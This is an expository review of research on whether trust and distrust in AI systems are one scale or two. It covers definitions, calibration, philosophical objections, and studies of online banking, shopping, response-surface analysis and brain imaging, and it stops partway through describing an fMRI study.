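# Trust and distrust in AI systems: whether they are separate attitudes, and how they shape reliance

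## What trust, distrust and reliance mean when the other party is a machine

Research on trust in AI systems covers people's attitudes towards chatbots, diagnostic software, self-driving cars and similar tools, and how those attitudes affect whether people act on the tools' output. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers do most of this work. They took much of their vocabulary from older studies of trust between colleagues and of autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is the low end of trust or a separate attitude that a person can hold alongside it.

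A paralegal might use a chatbot every day to summarise documents, draft letters and suggest sources. It makes her faster, but she looks up every reference it gives her because some have turned out not to exist. One could describe her as having medium trust in the chatbot, or as having both high trust and high distrust, since she confidently expects help but also expects some false references and watches for them.

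The choice affects what researchers measure. The questionnaire they use most often for trust in AI, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has seven items about trust and five about distrust. According to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, some researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve, while others compute two separate scores. Suppose the paralegal answers 6 to every item on a scale from 1 to 7. Reversing turns her five distrust answers into 2s, and her average comes to about 4.3. A colleague who answers 4 throughout gets 4.0. The two single scores are nearly the same, even though the paralegal reported both strong trust and strong distrust and her colleague reported neither.

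Whether distrust is separate from trust also affects design. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that lowering people's trust would make them follow less of a system's advice, right as well as wrong. To avoid only the wrong advice, people must be able to spot reasons not to rely on the system in a particular case. The paralegal's checking seems to be an example of this. If she checks because she distrusts the tool as well as trusting it, a designer could encourage the checking without putting her off the tool. If she checks only because her trust is moderate, anything that raises her trust will probably lead her to stop checking over time.

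### Trust as an attitude under risk

Most studies of AI that define trust use the definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people working with automated equipment. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, meaning that things may go wrong and the person would suffer if they did. The agent can be a machine or another person.

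Lee and See built on *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which was about managers and employees. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Lee and See's definition is similar, but they treat trust as an attitude, and a willingness is closer to an intention. They adopt a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. They separate trust from behaviour because workload and self-confidence also affect what an operator does, so a researcher who counts the action itself as trust will confuse their effects with those of trust.

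Both definitions make risk a precondition of trust. A person with nothing to lose has no need to trust anyone. Mayer and colleagues use this to distinguish trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring him bad news. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague he does not trust because he knows that a powerful manager would punish any cheating. In their model, a person compares their level of trust with the risk they perceive, and acts only if the trust is greater. The paralegal might therefore stop checking references for her own background reading but keep checking them for court filings, even though her trust has not changed.

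*Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes an approach that defines trust as confident positive expectations about another's conduct and distrust as confident negative ones. Distrust in this sense is more than a lack of trust. Someone with low trust is hesitant and unsure what to expect, while someone with high distrust is sceptical, fearful and vigilant. Distrust of an AI system is the expectation that it will fail or do harm, together with a wish to check it or avoid it. Lewicki and colleagues list checking and monitoring as typical behaviours of distrust, and Mayer and colleagues count monitoring as a sign that a person is *not* taking a risk on the other party. On either account, it would be odd to count the paralegal's checking as trust.

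### The objection that trust in machines is a category mistake

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition of trust to cases where the truster sees the other party as acting with a will of its own. They wrote that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Many philosophers think AI systems are like the weather in this respect. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, illustrates the difference between relying and trusting with a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month. The thief relies on her leaving again so he can burgle the house, but it seems wrong to say he trusts her in the way a patient trusts their doctor of fifteen years.

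On Annette Baier's account, the thief's case lacks reliance on the other person's goodwill. On Russell Hardin's, trust requires a belief that the other person takes your interests into account because they are yours. Hardin said he would not, in the usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. Hatherley argues that trusting a doctor places an obligation on her, and that we can blame her if she fails to meet it, whereas blaming diagnostic software for a missed tumour makes little sense. He concludes that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and that speaking of trusting them misapplies the concept. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same awkwardness by asking what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car.

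Some philosophers disagree. Georg Starke and co-authors have argued that medical AI systems count as agents because they play an active part in a social setting, and others have adapted theories of trust to fit machines. One defence is that people ordinarily talk about trusting machines. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, replies that everyday usage does not settle what can properly be trusted.

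Empirical researchers mostly set this argument aside. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) grant that the philosophers may be right about genuine trust, but researchers can still investigate whether people treat AI systems as things they can trust. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Separating the two questions seems fair for anyone studying attitudes, and Lee and See's definition makes it easy because it doesn't require the machine to have goodwill.

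A drawback of this move is that a high score on a trust questionnaire may reflect little more than an expectation that the software will work, which Hatherley would not call trust. Some philosophers also hold that monitoring excludes trust, as Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, because a person who keeps watch can be disappointed but not betrayed. On this view, the paralegal does not trust the chatbot's references at all, however much she likes the tool.

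### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude in the person. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the system that would justify trusting it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, whatever one thinks of it. In everyday speech people use "trust" loosely for all three, and so do some researchers. Baltes and colleagues criticise software engineering papers that measure programmers' trust by the rate at which they accept AI-generated code.

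People can rely on a machine too much or too little. In one accident that Lee and See describe, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, but the crew still trusted it and did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the equipment could have brought.

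People's reliance on a machine also does not always match their trust in it. An operator may trust a piece of automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and adopt them anyway. Convenience, an employer's wishes or a deadline could each explain this. Experiments on AI advice find similar gaps between the trust people report and what they do.

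A system's actual trustworthiness is distinct from the trustworthiness people perceive in it. A user who sees a chatbot write several excellent poems may conclude that it is highly competent and so trust it more, whether or not it is competent at legal research. Everett and colleagues stress that people form such impressions quickly and from little evidence. Engineers can make a system safer or more accurate, but they cannot directly control how trustworthy users think it is.

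### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the things a person can judge about an automated system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues say people look for in one another.

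For the paralegal's chatbot, performance includes how many of the references it gives are real. Process includes whether it looks references up in a database or generates them from patterns in text. Purpose includes whether the company behind it wanted to inform its users or mainly to keep them subscribed.

People often judge one basis of trust from another. After a hundred good answers, a user may assume that the method behind them is sound, though she knows nothing about it. Lee and See argue that trust suffers when such inferences conflict with each other or with what the user observes. They also argue that trust is fragile when it has only one basis and can be robust when it has several. This matters for chatbots because a daily user gets plenty of evidence about performance but hardly any about process.

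A person may distrust an AI system because of its purpose, even if it does well on everything else. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that raises premiums using a system that scores people's risk of future illness. Even if independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement, a customer may reasonably distrust it because the insurer earns more when the scores are high. The philosophers' objection is weaker in this case. Although the software has no motives, the company does, and the customer's distrust of the system is partly distrust of the people who use it on her.

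### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Neither high nor low trust is good in itself, so Lee and See focus on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. On a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Trust above the diagonal exceeds capability and leads to misuse, while trust below it falls short and leads to disuse. Lee and See label the lower region "distrust", but they mean only too little trust for the system in question, not the confident negative expectations that Lewicki and colleagues describe.

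For a single piece of advice, over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Good calibration helps with both errors but does not rule them out. If a system is right nine times in ten and a user believes exactly that, her trust is perfectly calibrated. But if she follows every answer, she will still over-rely one time in ten, because knowing the overall rate does not tell her which answer is wrong.

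Lee and See partly address this with what they call specificity, meaning that trust varies between a system's functions and over time. The paralegal's trust is somewhat specific, since she accepts summaries more readily than references. A trusting disposition also does not necessarily make people careless. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

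A person's trust can also be well calibrated by luck. Philosophers therefore distinguish trust that fits the facts from trust that rests on good evidence. Baltes and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on performance reports that turn out to be forged. Her trust is too high, even though it is reasonable given what she has read.

There are two main models of how trust and distrust relate to each other. In the one-dimensional model, they are opposite ends of a single scale, so more trust means less distrust. The paralegal's trust in the chatbot is then either moderate overall, or high for summaries and low for references. In the two-dimensional model, trust and distrust are separate scales, usually negatively correlated, and a person can be high or low on each. The paralegal can then be high on both, confident that the chatbot will help her and on guard against the references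 it invents.

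## One scale or two: the theoretical arguments

The two-dimensional model comes from sociology and management research, where the trusted party is usually a colleague, a supplier or a politician. AI researchers borrowed it because it seems to describe people who use a system heavily and still check it. But its supporters give several reasons for it, some of which are compatible with a single scale.

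### Luhmann's two ways of coping with uncertainty

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann started from the problem that other people could do far more things than anyone can plan for. Someone hiring a builder cannot think through everything he might do with her money. If she trusts him, she acts as though the bad outcomes will not happen. If she distrusts him, she treats them as likely and protects herself, perhaps by paying in instalments. Either way, she can stop deliberating and act. Scharowski and Perrig (2023) explain in *Distrust in (X)AI* that Luhmann therefore regarded trust and distrust as "functional equivalents", two ways of managing the same uncertainty.

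On this account, distrust is more than a lack of trust, since a person with neither attitude has not simplified anything. Distrust also takes more effort than trust. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), who reviewed research on distrust in organisations, report that McKnight and Chervany later refined this account, arguing that trust reduces complexity by itself but distrust does so only when combined with another strategy, such as monitoring. Luhmann also thought distrust was more emotional than trust. He linked distrust to the survival instinct and described trust as calm.

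These differences do not yet require two scales. A car's brake and accelerator work differently and feel different to use, but both change one speed. Luhmann made the stronger claim that trust and distrust "can be increased side by side", which Guo and colleagues quote in support of treating them as two judgments. He also held that trust needs distrust if it is to expand. A factory that employs quality inspectors has built distrust of its suppliers into its organisation, which lets its managers buy more from them. But Mayer and colleagues could explain the same purchases with one scale. Inspection lowers the risk that the managers weigh against their trust, so they can buy more while trusting the suppliers as much as before.

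### Hopes, fears and four combinations

In *Trust and Distrust*, Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) built the version of the two-dimensional model that AI researchers usually cite. They defined trust as confident positive expectations and distrust as confident negative expectations, and argued that the two differ in content, emotion and cause.

Trust concerns things a person hopes for, and goes with hope, faith and confidence. Distrust concerns things a person fears, and goes with fear, scepticism and cynicism. To argue that the two have different causes, Guo and colleagues draw a parallel with Frederick Herzberg's theory of job satisfaction. Herzberg held that the causes of dissatisfaction at work, such as poor conditions, are not simply the reverse of the causes of satisfaction, such as recognition. Repairing the heating stops complaints but does not make people love their jobs. Similarly,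 a leak of private conversations could make users afraid of a chatbot without changing their opinion of its writing, and a run of excellent answers might not remove the fear. In 1993, Sitkin and Roth had proposed more specifically that trust depends on whether someone performs a task reliably, and distrust on whether their values clash with those of the organisation.

Because trust and distrust can each be low or high, there are four combinations. Lewicki and colleagues describe them in their 2006 review, using examples from human relationships. The scheme also applies easily to a chatbot that writes good poems but gives poor references.

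Relationships tend to start with low trust and low distrust, when neither side knows much about the other. A new user who has heard little about chatbots neither expects one to write good poems nor fears that it will give false references. Reputation can change the starting point. Someone who has read about courts fining lawyers for citing invented cases will probably begin with some distrust.

High trust with low distrust develops after many good experiences and few bad ones. This would describe someone who has only ever asked the chatbot for poems, likes them, and now uses them without much editing. Lewicki and colleagues give the example of a farmer who leaves vegetables on a roadside stand and relies on passers-by to pay. The farmer also locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a few vegetables. Low distrust in this model therefore still allows some precautions, which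 makes it hard to say where high distrust begins.

Low trust with high distrust follows from the opposite history. Someone who has only asked the chatbot for references, and found that several were made up, will avoid it where possible. If her employer requires her to use it, she will ask it for as little as she can and put a lot of work into checking its answers. Lewicki and colleagues expect the same of people who cannot avoid a partner they distrust.

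A single scale cannot show high trust combined with high distrust. A user who has asked a chatbot for both poems and references might use it for more and more of her creative writing, but either not use it for bibliographies or check every entry. Lewicki and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Mancini of Italian political journalists, who cultivated politicians as sources but verified what the politicians told them before printing it. McKnight and Chervany give the example of the wartime cooperation between Roosevelt and Stalin.

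Lewicki and colleagues think such mixtures are probably more common than plain trust or plain distrust, because most relationships have many sides. They write that the proper answer to whether one trusts somebody is "to do what?" A defender of the single scale could agree and ask people to rate their trust separately for each task.

### The case for a single scale

Dictionaries mostly define distrust as a lack of trust, and many scholars have defined it similarly. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber defined trust as an expectation of competent performance and responsible conduct, and defined distrust by adding the word "not". The 1998 definitions also differ by one word, "positive" or "negative", so on their face they could describe two ends of one scale.

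In 2007 Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had published the 1995 model of organisational trust, defended placing trust and distrust on a single scale. McKnight and Chervany had written that most theorists agreed that trust and distrust were "separate constructs that are the opposites of each other". Schoorman and his colleagues answered that if the two are opposites, separating them adds little. They found no credible evidence that distrust is a distinct concept, and complained that researchers who reported measuring it had only reversed their questions about trust.

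This is partly an argument from economy, since a second scale should explain something that the first cannot. The single scale can explain quite a lot. Mayer and colleagues define trust in relation to a particular action, so it can be high for one task and low for another. They also let it depend on the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and someone can be high in one of these and low in another. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, object that because this model sets monitoring aside, it does not cover how people spot reasons not to rely on a system. They are right about the omission, but spotting such reasons could be a skill or a habit, which a designer could teach without assuming that users have a second attitude.

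Researchers on political trust disagree in the same way. *(Dis)trust, Conspiracy Beliefs, and Populism*, a 2025 chapter, places trust and distrust on one scale, on the ground that a person is unlikely to trust and distrust the same institution at once. Lahusen (2024), in *Trust and Distrust in Political Institutions*, treats trust and distrust as separate but interrelated, and complains that research has neglected distrust in favour of trust. AI research has the same imbalance. When Scharowski and Perrig searched a large computer science database in February 2023, they found 280 publications on trust and AI and six on distrust and AI. This is a good reason to study distrust, but researchers could do so by studying the lower half of one scale more closely, without adding a second scale.

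### A middle between trust and distrust

Some one-dimensional theorists treat any lack of trust as distrust, while others put a neutral region between the two. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz draws on Edna Ullmann-Margalit's argument for such a region in *Trust and Distrust* (2020). He says, for example, that he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners. But a person cannot both trust and distrust someone on the same matter, just as a cup of tea can be neither hot nor cold but cannot be both.

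*As if trust* (MacKenzie and Moore, 2024) describes Albert, who has a leaking roof. The roofer he is considering wants part of the money upfront and has mixed online reviews. Albert does not actively distrust the roofer, but he has few reasons to trust him.

Albert's case counts against equating distrust with a lack of trust, but it is compatible with a single scale, because he can be in the middle of one. The neutral region also explains some observations that people cite as evidence for two dimensions. If a company removes every reason for distrusting its chatbot, users may still not trust it, because they have only moved from the distrusting end to the middle. People who lose trust can also stop in the middle. Lynne Zucker argued in 1986 that when someone violates an expectation of trust, the result is confusion, not distrust.

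Some psychologists treat the middle region as a distinct state, suspicion, in which a person is unsure whether a message is true and so neither fully accepts nor dismisses it. Peters (2025), in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Basel and Brühl discussed this model in 2024 but judged that two dimensions fit best. Peters calls the suspicion model an interesting alternative and acknowledges that his earlier papers neglected it.

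Suspicion describes the paralegal well when she has read a new reference but not yet looked it up. It describes her overall attitude to the chatbot less well, because she doesn't hesitate to use it. A single scale can also put very different people in the middle. Albert is there because he has few reasons to trust or distrust. A journalist who has had years of good stories and several lies from the same politician has plenty of reasons for both, and might end up at the same point. A two-dimensional chart would show Albert as low on both trust and distrust, and the journalist as high on both.

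Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers could tell distrust from low trust by the mistakes people make. Trusting people should tend to miss violations, and distrusting people to see violations that have not occurred. When checking an AI's references, for example, a trusting user would tend to accept invented cases and a distrusting user to reject real ones. Someone who merely lacks trust should accept fewer invented cases than the trusting user and reject fewer real ones than the distrusting user. This result would show that distrust is more than low trust, but it would not settle whether the two need separate scales, because a single scale with a neutral middle predicts it too.

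### One scale applied twice

Most examples of simultaneous trust and distrust involve two tasks. Lewicki and colleagues imagine someone who trusts their spouse with the children but not with the sports car, because the spouse has little experience with a manual gearbox. Scharowski and Perrig suggest that people might trust ChatGPT to write an email and distrust it to play chess. Paaßen and colleagues think it appropriate to trust a system on the tasks its developers trained it for and to distrust it on other tasks. One scale is enough for each of these cases if people rate each task separately, so that ChatGPT would score high for email and low for chess.

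Scharowski and Perrig also ask how one scale could accommodate the aim of raising trust in trustworthy AI while raising distrust in untrustworthy AI. Again, these are different systems, so a designer can try to move users up the scale for the trustworthy ones and down it for the untrustworthy ones.

The claim that people trust and distrust a system at once could refer to different tasks, to different aspects of one task, or to the same aspect of one task at the same moment. Only the last would refute the one-dimensional model.

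A researcher can test whether different tasks explain the mixture by asking about trust and distrust separately for poems and for references. If people who trust the poems hardly distrust them, and people who distrust the references hardly trust them, one scale is enough. Asking only about "the chatbot" can hide this, because a user may think of poems when she reads a question about trust and of references when she reads one about distrust. A survey that pools different people or different times can also find a good deal of both attitudes even if nobody held both at once. Guo and colleagues point out that a firm's accountants may trust a partner whom its sales team distrusts, and that distrust at the start of an alliance may give way to trust later.

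Within a single task, a person can trust one aspect and distrust another. The Italian journalists presumably trusted politicians to know what was going on in government but doubted that they would always report it honestly. A lawyer might think that a chatbot finds relevant cases but dislike that the company stores her questions. One overall number would then not capture her whole attitude. But Mayer and colleagues already let judgments of ability, benevolence and integrity differ, and each of those could have its own scale from bad to good. A researcher would need ratings of both trust and distrust for each aspect to see whether the two mirror each other within it.

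Sitkin and Roth's proposal would be harder to fit on a single scale. If answers about trust depended only on reliability and answers about distrust only on values, averaging them into one score would combine judgments about two different things. Even then, reliability and values might each have a single scale.

It is harder to see how someone could, at the same moment, both trust and distrust a chatbot to give a genuine reference. If her trust is just the probability she assigns to the reference being genuine, and her distrust the probability of its being false, the two must add up to 1. They cannot both be high, and either one determines the other. For example, a user who puts the chance of a genuine reference at 0.9 must put the chance of a false one at 0.1.

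Even strong agreement with both the trust and the distrust questions would not show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Suppose the same user asks for twenty references and thinks each has an independent 0.9 chance of being genuine. She expects about eighteen genuine ones, so she is confident that the list will help her. The chance that all twenty are genuine is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12, so she should also be 88% sure that at least one is false. Her single estimate of 0.9 therefore leads to both the confident positive expectations and the confident negative ones that the 1998 definitions require.

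To show that trust and distrust are separate, researchers would therefore need to ask the same people about one aspect of one task at one time, and find that the two vary separately. High scores on both would not be enough. A warning might, for example, raise distrust of the references without changing trust in them. Or, among users with equal trust, differences in distrust might predict how often they check. Researchers would also need to account for careless answers, because noise alone keeps two measures of the same thing from mirroring each other perfectly.

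### Ambivalence

Supporters of two dimensions can reply that an attitude is not a probability. Psychologists call people ambivalent when they hold strong positive and strong negative attitudes to the same thing at once. Smokers who are trying to quit, for example, may both like and dislike cigarettes. Scharowski and Perrig borrow another example from the psychologists Priester and Petty, that of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it. On a scale from negative to positive, he would mark a point near the middle, as would people who have no feelings about death. Since Lee and See define trust as an attitude, trust in a machine could be ambivalent in the same way.

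The smoker's liking for the taste and her fear of cancer concern different aspects of smoking, but she can't have the taste without the risk, so both feelings bear on a single decision. The paralegal is in a similar position when she decides whether to open the chatbot. If her hopes and fears cancelled out, we would expect her to behave like someone with a mild opinion of it. Instead she uses it every day and looks up every reference. A researcher who recorded both attitudes could probably predict that better than one who recorded only the balance, even if each attitude has a different source.

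There is, then, a practical case for two scores when measuring attitudes to a system as a whole. D'Cruz would still say that distrust rules out trust for any single aspect of it, and neither Hamlet nor the smoker is a clear counterexample. Mild agreement with both positive and negative statements is also weak evidence of ambivalence. Scharowski and Perrig note that people with no strong opinion tend to agree with both, so a factor analysis that separates the two kinds of statement may partly reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

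### Distrust without bad intentions

Research on distrust between people focuses largely on motives. Guo and colleagues cite the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who in 1960 traced suspicion to what people know of a partner's intentions and capabilities, and they report that scholars often treat incompetence as a secondary cause of distrust. A chatbot that invents a reference, however, is not trying to harm anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that it makes sense to speak of trusting robots or governments only if such trust shares important features with trust between people. The same condition presumably applies to distrust.

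The philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of distrust, which D'Cruz discusses, suggests that a single scale might leave out a good deal. She holds that to distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment to do something and yet not rely on them to do it. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but she does not distrust them, because they have no commitment to do so. A chatbot arguably cannot commit itself to anything, although the company that sells it can.

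If a chatbot has no motives or commitments, distrusting it is close to simply expecting it to make errors, and a single scale works best in this case. A person's hope of competent help and fear of betrayal can grow together, because competence and loyalty are different things. But it is much harder to separate the hope that a chatbot's references will be correct from the fear that they will be incorrect.

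D'Cruz gives a reason to think more carries over. He imagines a nephew, newly qualified as a lawyer, who offers to represent a relative in a difficult court case. The nephew means well, but if he has a professional duty to know that the case is beyond his ability, distrusting him seems apt. A chatbot that presents invented references in the same confident tone as real ones resembles him. D'Cruz adds that this kind of distrust tends to spread to other domains, whereas trust is easier to confine to one. Someone who suspects that a person offering to do the wiring does not know the limits of his competence will also be wary of his offer to do the plumbing.

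If AI users behave likewise, one invented reference might damage their view of the chatbot's summaries more than many genuine references would improve it. That would be a problem for applying one scale to each task separately, because the ratings would not be independent, and a low rating on one task would affect the others more than a high rating would. A defender of the single scale could still explain the difference by saying that people give bad news more weight.

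Motives become relevant again when a user thinks about the people behind a system, as the customer in Paaßen and colleagues' insurance example does. But she distrusts the insurer, whereas any trust she has is in the software's accuracy, and a single scale used once for each would record both attitudes. Distrust of motives is also likely to feel different from distrust of competence. D'Cruz associates distrust of someone's will with resentment, and distrust of their competence with wariness or vexation. When a user agrees that a chatbot is "deceptive", she may mean that its maker misleads customers, or only that its mistakes are hard to spot. The cynicism in the 1998 model fits a complaint about the maker much better than a complaint about mistakes.

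## Earlier studies of online services and of the brain

Researchers who treat trust and distrust as separate attitudes often cite studies of online shops, online banks and brain activity. None of the studies described here tested an AI system. The nearest work is on recommendation agents, programs that suggest products to online shoppers. According to *It's Complicated* (Moody, Lowry and Galletta, 2015), Komiak and Benbasat found in 2008 that users both trusted and distrusted these agents. In the other studies, people mostly judged a company or a seller, who might cheat them. The case for measuring trust and distrust on separate scales is stronger when the other party has motives, so these results may not carry over to a chatbot that invents references by mistake.

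### Online banking

Benamati, Serva and Fuller (2006) surveyed more than 500 students at two universities about online banking and concluded in *Are Trust and Distrust Distinct Constructs?* that trust and distrust are distinct. Students who saw online banking as more trustworthy tended to trust it more and distrust it less, and those who distrusted it were less inclined to use it.

A single scale from distrust to trust predicts all of this. The case for two separate attitudes would be stronger if distrust helped to predict who would use online banking once trust was known. Benamati and colleagues compared how much each attitude contributed to the students' intentions, and found that trust "overwhelmed" distrust. Asking only about trust would probably have predicted these students' intentions almost as well as asking about both.

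### Website features that cause only one of the two

If Herzberg's theory of job satisfaction is a good parallel, some website features should cause distrust when they are missing without building trust when they are present. For example, spelling mistakes on a payment page may put a shopper off, but few people trust a shop because its spelling is correct.

*User Research in Human-Computer Interaction* (Heinz, 2015) includes a study that Heinz ran with Mirjam Seckler and three other colleagues. They recruited 221 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked 118 of them to describe a time when they had felt exceptionally distrustful of a website and the other 103 to describe a time when they had felt exceptionally trustful of one. The researchers sorted the stories by the feature that seemed to matter most in each.

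Visual design was the main feature in 20% of the distrust stories and 7% of the trust stories. Pop-ups and advertisements accounted for 13% of the distrust stories, and implausible promises for another 13%, but neither was the main feature in any trust story. Reviews, friends' recommendations and earlier experience of the site accounted for 26% of the trust stories and only one distrust story. Nearly half of the distrust stories were about a first visit, compared with a quarter of the trust stories, so people may need less experience of a site to distrust it than to trust it.

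These differences do not show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Seckler, Heinz and their colleagues acknowledge that the two might be the same construct with different causes. Their method may also have exaggerated the differences. Privacy worries were behind 24% of the distrust stories and 5% of the trust stories, while security signs, such as a second password, were behind 3% of the distrust stories and 21% of the trust stories. The researchers counted these as different features, but someone who fears for her data and someone reassured by a second password may both be thinking about whether their data is safe.

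The participants also rated the websites in their stories from 1 to 7. The distrusted sites averaged 2.5 for honesty and 2.6 for benevolence, but 3.6 for competence. Distrust of websites therefore seems to have had more to do with honesty and benevolence than with competence. This is another reason to be careful about applying the results to chatbots, whose users often worry about mistakes.

Because each participant told only one kind of story, the study could not show whether a feature changes one attitude without changing the other. Ou and Sia (2010), in *Consumer trust and distrust*, examined how website features affect both attitudes. They concluded that trust and distrust are separate because they involve different beliefs and have different causes and effects. Seckler, Heinz and their colleagues report that Ou and Sia found that good customer service raised trust but had no effect on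 distrust, while better content, working technology and a resemblance to other websites reduced distrust.

Other researchers have found different patterns. Chang and Fang (2013) found that a positive brand reduced distrust but did not affect trust. Andrade and colleagues (2012) had found the opposite for banks, where the brand and logo raised trust but did not affect distrust. Ou and Sia found that privacy policies and security signs affected both attitudes, but Chang and Fang found that they affected neither. In *Identify the antecedents of distrust in a website*, Yang, Sia and Ou (2015) surveyed 283 people and traced distrust partly to a lack of safeguards and third-party recognition. Their model covered only distrust, so it does not show whether the same features also affect trust.

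Some of the disagreement may come from which websites were studied. Ou and Sia used only two, and customer service probably matters more to a shop than to a news site. Some may also come from how researchers read their statistics. A feature could have a statistically significant effect on trust and a non-significant one on distrust even if the two effects were almost the same size, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below. To show that the feature affects trust more, researchers would have to test the difference between the two effects.

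### Ambivalence in online shopping

Moody and colleagues tried to combine the two models. Their hybrid model has three dimensions, for a seller's ability, goodwill and honesty, and each runs from negative to positive. A shopper can't think a seller both competent and incompetent, but she can think him competent and dishonest, and so trust and distrust him at once. They also assume that one serious failure can settle her judgment on a dimension. For example, if batteries arrive broken because the seller packed them carelessly, she won't judge him mostly competent for getting the address right. A defender of the single scale could accept much of this, since the model uses a single scale for each dimension.

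To test the model, the researchers recruited 521 American students, of whom 513 gave usable answers. The students imagined buying a pack of eight AA batteries and looked at one of eight versions of a fictitious shop's pages. Some versions had misspellings, the wrong picture, terrible reviews or requests for extra personal information. The students then rated the seller's competence, benevolence and integrity, and separately rated the seller's incompetence, malevolence and deceit. They also reported how willing they were to trust the seller and whether they felt conflicted.

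The simplest analysis subtracts each negative rating from its positive counterpart. A student who gives 6 for competence and 6 for incompetence gets a difference of 0, and so does one who gives 2 for both. The subtraction loses nothing important if trust and distrust are one scale, but if they are separate, these two students may behave differently despite having the same difference.

Polynomial regression can detect such a difference. For a positive rating P and a negative rating N, it fits the equation

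outcome = b0 + b1P + b2N + b3P² + b4PN + b5N²

The product PN lets the effect of one rating depend on the other, and the squares let the effects curve. A response surface is a graph of this equation, with P and N along the floor and the outcome as the height. If the two ratings form a single scale, only the difference P − N matters. The surface is then level along the line where P equals N, because the difference is 0 everywhere on that line, but it can still curve in other directions. Since (P − N)² equals P² − 2PN + N², a curved single scale requires b3 and b5 to be equal and b4 to be −2 times that value.

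Moody and colleagues compared three models by how much of the variation in the students' answers each explained:

| Model | Willingness to trust | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Three differences | 74.0% | 10.9% |
| Six separate ratings | 74.7% | 11.9% |
| Six ratings with squares and products | 76.1% | 34.2% |

They took the improvements, which were all statistically significant, as support for separate but related scales. For willingness to trust, separating the ratings added less than one percentage point. Two imperfect measures of the same attitude could also produce a gain that small, because the six-rating model can give more weight to the more accurate one.

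The improvement for ambivalence is much larger, but it came from adding squares and products, and a single scale can also produce a curve. People in the middle of one scale may feel torn because they are undecided, while people at either end feel sure. Moody and colleagues did not fit a curved single-scale model, so they cannot rule this out. Of the added terms, only the square of incompetence had a significant effect on ambivalence, and that effect was negative. For competence and incompetence, ambivalence was highest when both ratings were close to average. Moody and colleagues note that this contradicts the usual theory that ambivalence comes from strong opposing attitudes. The surfaces for the other two pairs fitted that theory better, but none of their squares or products was significant.

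The results for willingness to trust are better evidence against a single scale, although the effect is small. For benevolence and malevolence, the coefficients of the two squares were 0.134 and 0.147, and that of the product was 0.296. If the two traits formed a single scale with a curved effect on trust, the product's coefficient would be about −0.28, and students who rated both traits high, both average or both low would be equally willing to trust. Instead, those who rated both high or both low were more willing than those who rated both near the average. But for integrity and deceit the pattern was reversed, which is hard to explain. Some students may also tend to agree with most statements, which would raise both ratings whatever they thought of the seller. All the squares and products together explained only another 1.4 percentage points of the variation.

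### Trust and distrust in the brain

In *What Does the Brain Tell Us About Trust and Distrust?*, Dimoka (2010) used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. She created four fictitious online auction sellers, one for each combination of high or low trust with high or low distrust.

Fifteen people took part in the scanning. They saw a seller's profile for three seconds and then read a statement about that seller. Five seconds later a scale from 1 to 7 appeared, and they pressed a button to show how much they agreed. Some statements expressed trust, such as that the seller would keep the buyer's best interests in mind. Others expressed distrust, such as that the seller was likely to do something harmful. For comparison, on a few items they only had to press a specified button. The session lasted about 34 minutes.

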